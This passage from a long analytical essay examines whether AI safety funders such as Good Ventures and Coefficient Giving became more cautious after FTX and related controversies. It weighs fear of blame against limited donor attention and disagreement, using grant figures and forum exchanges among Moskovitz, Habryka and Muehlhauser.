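In Habryka's account, funders can narrow what they support without anyone being a coward. Suppose a donor tells the staff who recommend grants that he would rather avoid embarrassing projects unless they are very good. This mild preference allows exceptions, but someone has to argue for each one. If the donor discussed each of 40 unusual proposals for an hour, he would approve 30 of them. But the staff can get only five hours of his time a year, so they choose five proposals to discuss and reject the other 35, at least 25 of which he would have funded. He never hears about the rejected proposals, so he has no reason to think that anyone is being too strict.

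The staff can still recommend proposals that plainly need no discussion, so projects that are obviously low risk do better than equally safe projects that take longer to explain. This hurts small projects most, because a $5 million grant may justify an hour of the donor's attention, while a $50,000 stipend does not.

Unclear boundaries make this worse. Lightcone described the limits on rationality community building as confusing and still under discussion. Habryka said several organizations had received strong hints from Open Philanthropy that they could lose all their funding if they began working in one of the dropped areas. He said several staff members had confirmed this to him, though they might make exceptions when the work was a small part of what an organization did. On those terms, an AI policy group with a budget of $2 million would be foolish to start a $50,000 project on digital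 minds. It would never apply for funding for the project, so there would be no rejection on record.

This part of Habryka's account relies mostly on private conversations, but Moskovitz accepted, relying on Habryka's reading of the staff, that his decisions had produced "a chilling effect". He replied that he had not intended this and would try to reduce it, but that he had needed to decide in broad strokes for practical reasons. His reply is some of the best evidence for Habryka's account, because he had little reason to concede the point. It supports the idea that caution grew as it passed down the organization, but it does not explain why Moskovitz was cautious in the first place.

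Habryka suspected that the staff's judgement would suffer too. In the debate with Muehlhauser, he argued that Open Philanthropy needed to stay "in-sync" with its main donor and that repeated disagreement would damage the relationship. He therefore expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of how much good a project would do to be least accurate on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation. This is hard to check from outside, and Habryka did not claim to have observed it in a particular grant.

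The harm the rule did depends on whether rejected projects could find money elsewhere. Habryka thought Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and that his team had consistently found funding for right-of-center work. Habryka then offered to bet that Good Ventures' share was above 90%, excluding grants that other donors would have made anyway, though he conceded that it could be much lower in AI policy. Both men therefore thought AI policy groups probably had more alternatives than the 95% figure suggests. Lightcone did not have the same alternatives, because it depended on donors who liked the rationality community.

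### Evidence from other funders and from Washington

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that supports AI safety research among other things, gave a less partisan account in 2023. Replying to a LessWrong user who suspected that AI safety donations speed up AI development, the manager mentioned in passing that the fund had been unable to make a small number of promising grants "for legal or PR reasons". One of the fund's managers tried to put the applicant for the best of these grants in touch with other funders.

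This is the closest thing here to direct evidence of a defensive choice, because a grantmaker rated the proposals highly and they were still blocked. The manager had no obvious grievance and wrote before Good Ventures announced its exits. But a legal obstacle is not evidence of fear, and the manager did not say how many of the grants raised only PR concerns or what those concerns were. "PR" suggests dislike of controversy more than fear of failure. The effort to find other funders suggests the managers still wanted the projects to happen.

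The same manager cited the risk that one unexpectedly bad grant would wipe out all the good done by the others, a reason for caution that has nothing to do with blame.

Habryka has made similar complaints about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn and others through a grantmaking process that Habryka helped build. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, he called the fund risk averse. It normally lets selected people make quick "speculation grants" so that applicants don't have to wait for its slow annual round. That year, according to Habryka, it stopped these grants for all advocacy organizations, about 25 of which had been expecting the money. He estimated that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He gave no reason for the decision, and either fear of blame or a legal concern about political work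 could explain it.

He also objected to a rule that permanently bars applicants who do anything resembling the advocacy of violence, even telling jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. The rule may reflect fear of blame for a bad outcome, since people would certainly blame a funder whose grantee had inspired an attack, but many donors would adopt it on principle. Habryka is again an interested party, because he was planning a rival grantmaking system at the time.

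MacAskill makes a broader criticism and names FTX as the cause. In October 2025 he wrote that after FTX collapsed, the core of effective altruism had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for the movement's brand instead of which ideas were true, important and underappreciated. He thought this had failed even to help the brand, since years of talk about improving it had mainly made online discussion dwindle and convinced more people that the movement was fading away. He also thought it could lead people to work on the wrong things. Because some projects do vastly more good than others, choosing slightly the wrong focus might mean doing a tenth as much good.

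His testimony is credible because he had advised the Future Fund and saw the aftermath from the inside. He said he did not know what the right decisions had been in the first months, when the situation was extremely difficult. But he was writing about how people communicate and gave no example of a refused grant. He described a dislike of controversy, and argued that the movement will always be controversial because it promotes unpopular ideas, so a little more controversy does less harm than people think. That argument wouldn't reassure a funder who was afraid of backing the next FTX.

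Critics also object to caution in Washington. In a LessWrong discussion, an OpenAI employee argued that AI safety people working on policy there were too slow to speak openly about the danger after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The employee thought they had behaved too conventionally, and that at least one person with solid Washington credentials should have become a public rallying point for people worried about an AI takeover. The employee was criticising a dislike of controversy, and possibly ordinary professional habit. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, so it is difficult to separate any effect of the scandal from the caution that policy staff would have shown anyway.

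The same employee acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to see what policy staff achieve, because the staff can't talk about much of it. Muehlhauser has also defended quiet work. He credited most of the concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips and the AI companies' safety policies, to dozens of people who had worked mostly behind the scenes for years. But he also wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue for that view loudly and repeatedly, because a lack of political will is the main obstacle to reducing the risk. If he is right, some of the silence in Washington was part of a reasonable division of labour.

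The employee also admitted to having hesitated, at least once, to state a sincere belief in public after imagining that Conjecture, an AI company that campaigns on AI risk, would put the quotation on the side of a truck. This is a first-hand account of how the prospect of public criticism affected a decision, which is rare in this debate. However, the criticism would have been for an opinion, whether or not the opinion turned out to be correct. The employee was unsure whether the hesitation had been justified, but expected it to keep influencing what they said.

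## The funder's own account: responsibility, attention and disagreement

Moskovitz explained the exits himself in the comments under the Good Ventures announcement that Berger posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June 2024. He later deleted his account, so the forum now lists his comments as anonymous. But others in the thread replied to him by name, and readers discussing *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* on LessWrong attributed several of the main remarks to him.

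Moskovitz objected most to the idea that the exits were only about public relations. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right. Many readers took that as an admission that he was protecting his image, so he withdrew the reply and said he had been glad to see Habryka mention other costs. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". Habryka said he had not meant PR alone either.

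In Habryka's later summary, Moskovitz simply became more concerned about his reputation. One person in the LessWrong discussion thought this left out important detail and made Moskovitz look bad. Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad picture but was uncomfortable with what it implied. Neither Habryka nor the commenter doubted that reputation had played some part.

### Answering for what the money does

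Moskovitz believed he was responsible for whatever his money paid for, even if someone else had picked the grant. He wrote that he could not know all his grantees, but could not separate himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise". He no longer wanted to wake up to find that a grantee had used his money to give a platform to someone he loathed.

He said he had deferred to others for a long time, until it became too much. He no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave such decisions to its staff. He had first tried a more precise approach, but found that he couldn't predict well enough from his impression of a grant when he made it how he would feel about the result, so he withdrew from whole areas.

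Moskovitz did not say how many grants had disappointed him, so outsiders can't tell whether he had learned that these areas were riskier than they looked or had overreacted to a little bad luck.

Responsibility and fear of blame usually lead to the same decision, but they would affect a donor who gave in secret differently. Fear of blame wouldn't stop the donor from funding an embarrassing project as long as nobody found out, but a sense of responsibility would still make the donor care what the project did. Nobody can run this test on Moskovitz, but two of his remarks come close to it, and they support opposite conclusions.

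A commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent organization with a large sum, which the organization could then use to fund unusual work without involving Moskovitz. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept the excuse and not blame him. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked Good Ventures because they thought it had supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and the only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported Boudin in later years. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little. An endowment would have had little appeal to Moskovitz if he had cared only about what his money did, because the money would still have come from him.

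The other remark fits responsibility better. Moskovitz wanted Open Philanthropy to recommend the dropped areas to other donors, and said he would even be happy to leave its board to make it more independent. Habryka doubted that this would protect him, since any grant made through Open Philanthropy would still affect his reputation. Moskovitz agreed that this could well be true. He wrote that having a second large foundation in the field had not protected him before, because after FTX outsiders saw him as "just another" follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. He therefore expected to take some of the blame whoever paid, but still wanted the work to continue with someone else's money.

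The remark about FTX is also the most direct evidence that one of the three episodes affected the field's main donor. It describes how one funder's disgrace can damage the reputations of others, which suggests that adding funders to a small field does not always reduce the blame each one faces.

But the loss of FTX also changed what he expected from other donors. While FTX was giving money away, he had felt that the field was gaining other large donors. Afterward, he no longer believed more would come, and he became fixated on the shortage. A donor in that position could reasonably cut back because he had less help, even if nobody had ever criticized him over FTX. He did not include the OpenAI grant or the board crisis among his reasons for the exits.

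### What runs out before the money

Moskovitz wrote that Good Ventures had reached a point where money felt almost infinite and its leaders assumed everything else was too. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as more limited than capital. Even when staff did most of the work on a grant, he spent some energy on nearly every area, partly because people wrote to him privately to argue about where each area's boundaries should be.

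His example was insect welfare. He had long considered whether to fund it instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs. Nobody had convinced him yet, though he thought somebody might. The sums were small, but there were more and more areas like it. He said he would much rather have someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

A donor who is short of attention may drop excellent projects without fearing blame. Suppose one area receives $100 million a year and takes 100 hours of his time, while another receives $2 million and takes 20 hours. He directs $1 million per hour in the large area but only $100,000 per hour in the small one, so the small area would have to do ten times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of his time. If it did only five times as much, he would be right to drop it, even though its grantees could correctly say that their work did more good per dollar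 than most of what he still funded.

Moskovitz considered more than size when choosing which areas to exit. He said he had focused on those where his conviction was low and the potential for "pain" was high. He therefore kept some very stressful work that he believed in, including the couple's national political work that year, despite his anxiety about possible retribution. He also said Good Ventures would still fund a lot of weird things, and that AI safety deserved more of its energy and attention.

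Despite his low conviction, he said in the reply he later withdrew that he generally believed the dropped areas were all valuable, at least in expectation. He worried that research on digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He then clarified that he did not think the research was bad on balance and hoped another funder would pay for it and help explain it to the public.

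A commenter objected that other funders might be less careful about the movement's image, and that journalists would still connect their projects to effective altruism. FTX had quickly funded things that looked bad, which had hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation as well as its own. Moskovitz answered that having more funders reduces some risks some of the time, and that energy and tolerance for stress were also limited. A new funder for research on digital minds could take on some of the arguing and explaining, but it is harder to see how that would protect AI safety's reputation if the research itself makes the field look silly.

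Whether this exit was defensive depends largely on whether he expected another donor to fund the research. If he did, he could leave without believing that the world would be worse off. If he expected nobody to, he was knowingly giving up something valuable, and it would matter how much of his reluctance came from wanting to avoid blame. He said he hoped for another donor, but didn't say how likely he thought that was.

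### Fewer explanations and more guesses

Criticism also made Moskovitz less willing to explain himself. He refused to go through particular decisions because, he said, critics used each new piece of information for another attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". His earlier phrase in the thread, "attack surface", referred to attacks from effective altruists. He joked that Good Ventures had not explained itself more fully on the forum because it had tried that before.

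He pointed out that, as almost the only large funder in some areas, he was blamed even for things Good Ventures did not do. Staying silent at least gave his critics less to argue with.

But silence was likely to worsen the chilling effect, which Moskovitz had not intended and was hoping to reduce. A commenter warned him that confusion builds up when decisions go unexplained, and that more of it then comes out when people get a chance to talk. Moskovitz eventually said that he felt incapable of being heard correctly and would stop commenting.

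Five months later, and about five months before Open Philanthropy replied in writing to Habryka's podcast, Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog that most of the explanations he had heard for particular rejections were wrong. He said Open Philanthropy often turned down work it considered good because another funder suited it better or because the team had other priorities that quarter. He also said the organization regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had just stopped funding.

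He also called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence against blame for the field's narrowness, because a dominant funder that rules out a few areas narrows the field much more than a small donor with a narrow interest does.

His evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated controversy was more concrete. In January 2025 he posted about 30 examples, collected by a colleague, of staff and grantees criticizing frontier AI companies. He later corrected the list because two examples came from journalists Open Philanthropy had not funded. Most of the rest were individuals' social media posts, so they show that staff and grantees felt able to criticize powerful companies, but not that Open Philanthropy would fund a campaign against one.

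Muehlhauser said Good Ventures did fund work that engaged with Republicans, including fellows at Horizon, an organization that places technology experts in government. When someone asked him which kinds of right-of-center advocacy it would not fund, he did not reply. Another commenter had already explained that people need to know about such restrictions when choosing a career, because someone who cares about a subject the dominant funder won't support might do better to earn money and donate it than to look for a job in that field.

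### What each explanation predicts

Fear of blame, moral disagreement and limited attention should lead a donor to cut different areas, and to bring them back for different reasons.

| Explanation | Areas the donor cuts | When they return | Other donors funding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Those where a failure would be public and easy to trace to the donor | When critics lose interest or the subject becomes respectable | Welcome, if the blame moves too |
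| Moral disagreement | Those the donor thinks wrong or unimportant, even if nobody complains | When the donor changes his mind | Unwelcome if he thinks the work wrong |
| Limited attention | Those that take a lot of time for the money involved | When he has more time or other people share the work | Welcome |

Moskovitz disagreed with some of the work. He was not convinced about insects, which is enough to explain why he stopped funding work on them, though this was a disagreement about priorities more than morals. He also told Habryka that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values, and was only trying to get back to living by his own. Disagreement does not explain why he stopped funding research on digital minds, because he said such minds were within his circle of moral concern and wanted someone else to fund the research.

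Fear of bad press cannot be the whole explanation either, since most of the recent bad press had been about areas that Good Ventures kept. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid hostile articles would have stopped funding work on catastrophic risk from AI first. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but said he came from the "less is less" school of PR. He thought funding fewer things would bring fewer attacks, and he began with things he felt less strongly about. Fear of bad press may still have led him to cut more areas than he otherwise would have.

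The announcement of the exits drew more than 140 comments, many from people who were upset or worried, so exiting was an odd choice if he mainly feared criticism from effective altruists. But a donor worn out by these critics might also have chosen to exit, because one bad month may be easier to bear than years of arguing about where each boundary should be.

In Moskovitz's account, fear of blame and limited attention are almost impossible to separate. He counted stress, and the effort of persuading people and defending decisions, among the burdens of making a grant, so criticism used up some of his attention. A donor who drops an area because defending it is exhausting can fairly be said both to have run short of energy and to have given in to his critics. A record of how he spent his time would show the hours he spent answering complaints, but not whether he minded the lost time or the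 complaints themselves.

Concern for reputation is also hard to interpret. A reader of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* suggested that Moskovitz cared less about his reputation itself than about what it made possible, such as political influence. If he wanted that influence to reduce risks from AI, he was not just protecting himself, but outsiders would see the same decisions either way.

The funder may never have had an agreed private ranking of the options that could tell these motives apart. Berger told a commenter that his staff would disagree about how serious the downsides of the new limits were.

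### The areas that came back

According to an update to the Good Ventures announcement on 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the exits, the foundation would again support work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. The update played down the change because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

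It mostly named areas connected to AI, where Moskovitz had said he wanted to spend his energy. It did not mention wild animals, the rationality community or insect welfare, which had not convinced him. This fits a mixture of disagreement and limited attention quite well. It fits a severe shortage of attention less well, because judging proposals case by case takes more of a donor's time than refusing them all.

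Fear of blame is harder to test here. If it had kept Good Ventures away from digital minds, Good Ventures might have returned to the area because the subject had become more respectable or because other donors now shared the risk. But those donors would also have shared the work, so limited attention could also explain a return after they joined.

The return of right-of-center policy is even weaker evidence of why Good Ventures had stayed away, because American politics had changed in the meantime. Muehlhauser had written in November 2024 that the boundaries might shift, and that grantees were likely to work more with Republicans, who were about to control the presidency and both houses of Congress. By October 2025 a donor could have reconsidered simply because the work had become more useful.

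Reopening an area may not bring back the people who would have worked in it. Muehlhauser's team had found few good right-of-center proposals despite years of looking. Habryka thought the team rarely met the people who could do such work well, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. If he is right, the funders' reluctance caused some of the shortage, and the shortage could outlast the restriction by several years.

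## Whether AI safety funding became more cautious

The areas that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 had made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. If blame made funders more cautious in general, it should also have affected how much they gave in the remaining areas, whom they funded and what rules they followed.

### The pause after FTX

In November 2022, as FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new funding for work aimed at the long-term future, including AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Karnofsky, who announced the pause, hoped it would last about a month. Open Philanthropy still honoured its existing commitments, made some urgent grants and kept its calls for applications open.

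Staff used the pause to set a new bar for grants. They ranked nearly all the grants of this kind that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, placing one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They divided the list into tiers and picked a cut-off that the budget could sustain. About 40% of the money from those 18 months would have cleared the new bar outright, and another 30% would have cleared it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have cleared it overall. The pause ended by early 2023, and Karnofsky expected total spending on the long-term future to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

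Nearly half of what Open Philanthropy had recently funded would no longer have qualified. A smaller budget alone could have hit unusual projects hardest. For example, a funder with $100 million could fund all of 100 proposals costing $1 million each, of which 60 are conventional and 40 are unusual. If its budget fell to $50 million, it would fund only the 50 it ranked highest. If three-quarters of the unusual proposals were in the bottom half, it would fund 40 conventional projects and 10 unusual ones. Unusual projects would fall from 40% of its grants to 20%, even though the funder had become no more cautious. They would also return if the budget recovered, so a later rise in unusual grants would not prove that funders had become less cautious.

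The new bar favoured easily evaluated work in one respect. Open Philanthropy would fund marginal proposals only if they did not take too long to investigate, and a stranger with an unfamiliar idea usually takes longer to investigate than a former grantee. Saving staff time is enough to explain this rule, but a stranger could still have lost out to a familiar applicant whose proposal was no better.

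The last step in the claim requires a record of what decision-makers privately thought best, and the ranking is close to that. Open Philanthropy did not publish it, though several grantees, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, said they would be happy for it to reveal their tiers. One person who made the same offer later withdrew it because they expected readers to misinterpret the tiers. If Lightcone had ranked above groups that kept their funding after 2024, outsiders would know that something other than the staff's view of its merits had been decisive, but not whether that was fear.

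### How much the funder has given since

In a review of 2023, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled its annual giving in two years, to over $750 million, and had more than doubled its staff, to about 110. These figures cover all its causes, so AI safety funding could have fallen even as the total rose. Emily Oehlsen, who leads the organization's work on AI safety and biosecurity, gave more specific figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and Berger gave separate figures for technical research in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

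| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and AI safety alone should pass that amount in 2026. In March, however, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff might spend their time starting organizations that would grow later.

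These are commitments, some of which will take years to spend. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and probably $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Even spread over three years, Epoch's funding comes to about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years.

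The comparison also starts from 2024, a weak year at least for technical research, where Berger acknowledged a "slow start." A critic could argue that fear of blame had made 2024 a low point. A comparison with 2021, before FTX collapsed, would be more useful. Still, a funder that increased its commitments almost sixfold in two years does not appear to be pulling back overall.

Oehlsen said the increase was mainly because she thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. Berger added that more capable AI models had made experimental safety research easier, which left money and talent as the main constraints. These reasons don't imply that the funder overcame a fear of blame, but any such fear was too weak to prevent the increase.

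### More money does not mean more risk

Funders can spend more and still make only low-risk grants. The best test case is Resolution, a non-profit set up in June 2026 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, when the organization was about a month old. It was over five times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

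According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical research that would give people more confidence in alignment or, failing that, provide evidence of why alignment is hard. Nobody can know whether this will work, so the possible scientific results vary widely.

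Resolution's founding team is much easier to defend than its research. The team includes Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured academic post to work on alignment. If they achieve nothing, critics can say that Coefficient Giving spent too much on excellent researchers working on a hard problem. That would be far less embarrassing than helping a company speed up AI development. The grant could therefore achieve a great deal or nothing, yet it is easy to justify, and a funder that feared blame might find that combination attractive.

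Much of the rest goes to teams with strong records. For example, the January 2026 announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one established research organization. Funders would produce this pattern whether they copied one another or independently recognized good work.

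Grants have also become larger. The $157 million for technical research in 2025 went to more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks came in 2026. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch together received commitments of nearly $300 million. Large grants usually go to people the funder already trusts, but they make its overall results less predictable. Hardly anyone will notice if one of 200 small grants fails, but if Resolution fails, the loss will be about a sixth of a $1 billion budget.

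Berger's example of a good early bet is much smaller. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave some Stanford students $250,000 for a side project, a summer program for people entering AI safety. The program started with five fellows and became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Berger chose a success and did not say how many similar bets failed. But 40 grants of that size would come to $10 million, too little for Coefficient Giving's 2026 total to show whether it had made them.

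### Faster decisions and a closed call

Coefficient Giving has also changed how it approves grants. According to Oehlsen, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. To illustrate the new speed, she cited an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

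Requiring fewer approvals gives fewer people the chance to block a grant out of fear. If each approver independently has a 20% chance of blocking an awkward proposal, it has a 51% chance of getting past three of them and an 80% chance of getting past one. But someone who approves a grant almost alone can't share the blame with a committee, and might block more proposals as a result. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the organization treats the first person whose quick decision goes badly.

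The faster process may also help low-risk grants most, while riskier or less clear-cut proposals may take as long as before. Berger described shorter investigations as a change for "lower-risk grants", and Oehlsen said her team had cut steps especially for grants that were clearly good enough.

Coefficient Giving made it harder for people it didn't already know to get AI governance funding when it closed its open call for applications. Its *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, had invited individuals and organizations anywhere in the world to apply. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), said his team had closed the call so that staff could identify gaps in the field and headhunt founders to fill them. He would rather have had enough staff to keep the call open as well.

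Headhunting is not necessarily timid. Muehlhauser said much of the team's success with it came from finding founders outside its immediate networks, and one project he wanted was a credible scorecard of AI companies, which some of those companies would surely dislike. But a funder can headhunt only for gaps it has noticed, so people with ideas it hasn't considered need a way to apply. Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's letter against acting as if the funder had all the answers and grantees were almost its subcontractors.

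Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which Oehlsen announced in her update, partly restores one. It is a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety organizations, supported by talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. It suits people who want to start an organization better than those who want a year's salary to think.

Staff shortages could explain much of this. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over 250 working days, $100 million comes to $400,000 a day, so spending the staff's time on small stipends is as hard to justify as spending the donor's.

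The blogger Scott Alexander was not satisfied with this explanation. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organizations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why Coefficient Giving did not give it to them. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars using common sense. Muehlhauser replied that a good organization might want other donors, have received a grant recently, be waiting for Coefficient Giving's staff to look at it again, or only have uses for the money that fell below its funding bar. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's examples.

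Only one commenter in that discussion tied caution to any of the three episodes. They thought the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", which seemed to be a reason to make AI grants carefully, but said public reflection on the mistake would help more than hiring more talented grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, wrote that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. That counts against the fear explanation, because funders who feared blame would have reason to investigate more thoroughly to defend their decisions if a grant failed.

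Berger wrote in March 2026 that as Coefficient Giving grows and works with more donors, there will be a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation toward increased risk aversion". He wanted to keep making bets that seem weird. He linked the temptation to the organisation's growth and did not mention FTX, OpenAI or past criticism. He presumably thought some caution was appropriate because a funder has to answer to the people whose money it handles.

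### The "legibility trap"

A former director of philanthropy at Google argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that fast giving creates a "legibility trap", in which funders in a hurry back what they can check quickly, usually work that resembles what they already know. People with firsthand knowledge of a problem but without the usual credentials take longer to assess, so on this account they get less money than their work deserves.

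The former director's main example was a $2 million grant to a Black-led group working against gun violence. Google's rules did not require an executive to approve a grant of that size, but Google still wanted a senior vice president's signature. This looks like an attempt to avoid blame, though the former director attributed it to unfamiliarity rather than bad faith. It is one case from outside AI safety, and the author had only medium confidence that such groups lose out systematically.

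The argument only partly applies to AI safety, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Its point about speed does apply, and it makes the 12-day grant seem less daring. A funder can vet a Fields Medal winner in 12 days, but it would struggle to vet an unknown 22-year-old that quickly, even if it had no fear of blame.

Some researchers make a similar complaint about conceptual work on alignment, which aims to clarify what it would take for a very capable AI to be safe and often involves no experiments. In LessWrong discussions, one argued that universities and journals cannot judge such work because they have no field devoted to it, and that a funder that relies on credentials at all signals to young people that it will not pay for anything strange. Another thought Open Philanthropy favoured experiments that ordinary academics could carry out and funders could easily assess, and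 neglected the theory needed to use AI safely for alignment research. Resolution's grant partly addresses the second complaint, because much of the money will pay for theory, but does little about the first.

One private donor has considered going much further, proposing in *Alignment Fellowship* to pay about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked. The donor's reason was that people do worse work when they constantly worry about how others will judge it.

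But a critic who had built up an AI policy organization made almost the opposite complaint. The critic found that the five largest institutional funders judged most AI governance applications informally, without written scoring criteria, and wanted them to adopt the points systems common elsewhere in philanthropy. A funder afraid of blame would have good reason to adopt one, because scores help justify a grant that later fails. That these funders hadn't done so suggests they weren't trying very hard to make their decisions defensible. They may still have favoured applicants they knew, since informal judgement leaves room for that.

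### Smaller funders

Coefficient Giving's choices matter less if applicants can get funding elsewhere. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compiles rough funding estimates for the main funders, some of which overlap because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
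| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than Oehlsen's $351 million because it includes all public grants from two funds, which cover a different range of work. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total will fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Much of that change depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and also includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people in this work.

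Small proposals depend on much smaller funders. Manifund, an online platform, made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants averaging about $1.8 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is going through a transition that may delay funding. The bulletin's current estimate for the fund is $3 million, less than it has paid out in the past. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, plans to make about $4 million in quick grants to individuals and new projects. An unknown researcher could therefore find it harder to get money during a boom, depending on which of these funds were working well.

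The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Habryka has called risk averse, has made unusually varied grants. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) lists past grants for longevity research, a pronatalist group and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. But the fund's evaluators have little time for each application. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the fund four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter. Evaluators are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, which would give them about nine minutes per application, enough to do little more than check whether they have heard of the applicant. Mowshowitz spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still feels short of time.

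Mowshowitz expects new donors to put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" and to miss small or weird opportunities. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform, is meant to prevent this. Donors can follow whichever evaluators they trust, and nobody can veto a grant that another donor wants to make. Both men have an interest in promoting it, since Habryka runs the platform and evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct.

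The most surprising name on the platform's provisional list of donors is Moskovitz, with about $5 million for the first round. The platform was run by his most persistent critic, and although he would control where his own money went, he could not stop other donors from funding things he disliked. He had said that critics blamed him for other people's grants, so his willingness to join suggests he had become more tolerant of this kind of risk by July 2026, at least for a small sum.

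### What a real test would need

The spending figures rule out a general retreat, but not a narrower one from projects whose failure would embarrass the funder.

Lists of approved grants are not enough to test whether funders became more cautious. Suppose a funder made 20 controversial grants in 2021 and 10 in 2024. If it received 100 controversial proposals in both years, its approval rate halved. If it received 100 in 2021 and 50 in 2024, the rate did not change, and the question is why fewer people applied.

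A proper test would use all the applications a funder received before and after the FTX collapse and the board crisis. The OpenAI grant is harder to test because blame for it built up over years. Raters who did not know when an application arrived or what happened to it would score its novelty, the applicant's standing and how controversial the project would be. They would separately score how badly a failure would reflect on the funder, since a controversial project may pose little risk to it. Researchers would then compare proposals that the funder's staff had considered equally good. If fear of blame made the funder more cautious, approval rates should have fallen for proposals whose failure would embarrass it and held steady for the rest. If money was short, approval rates should have fallen for the weaker proposals of both kinds. If staff time was short, they should have fallen for small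 projects and those that took a long time to check.

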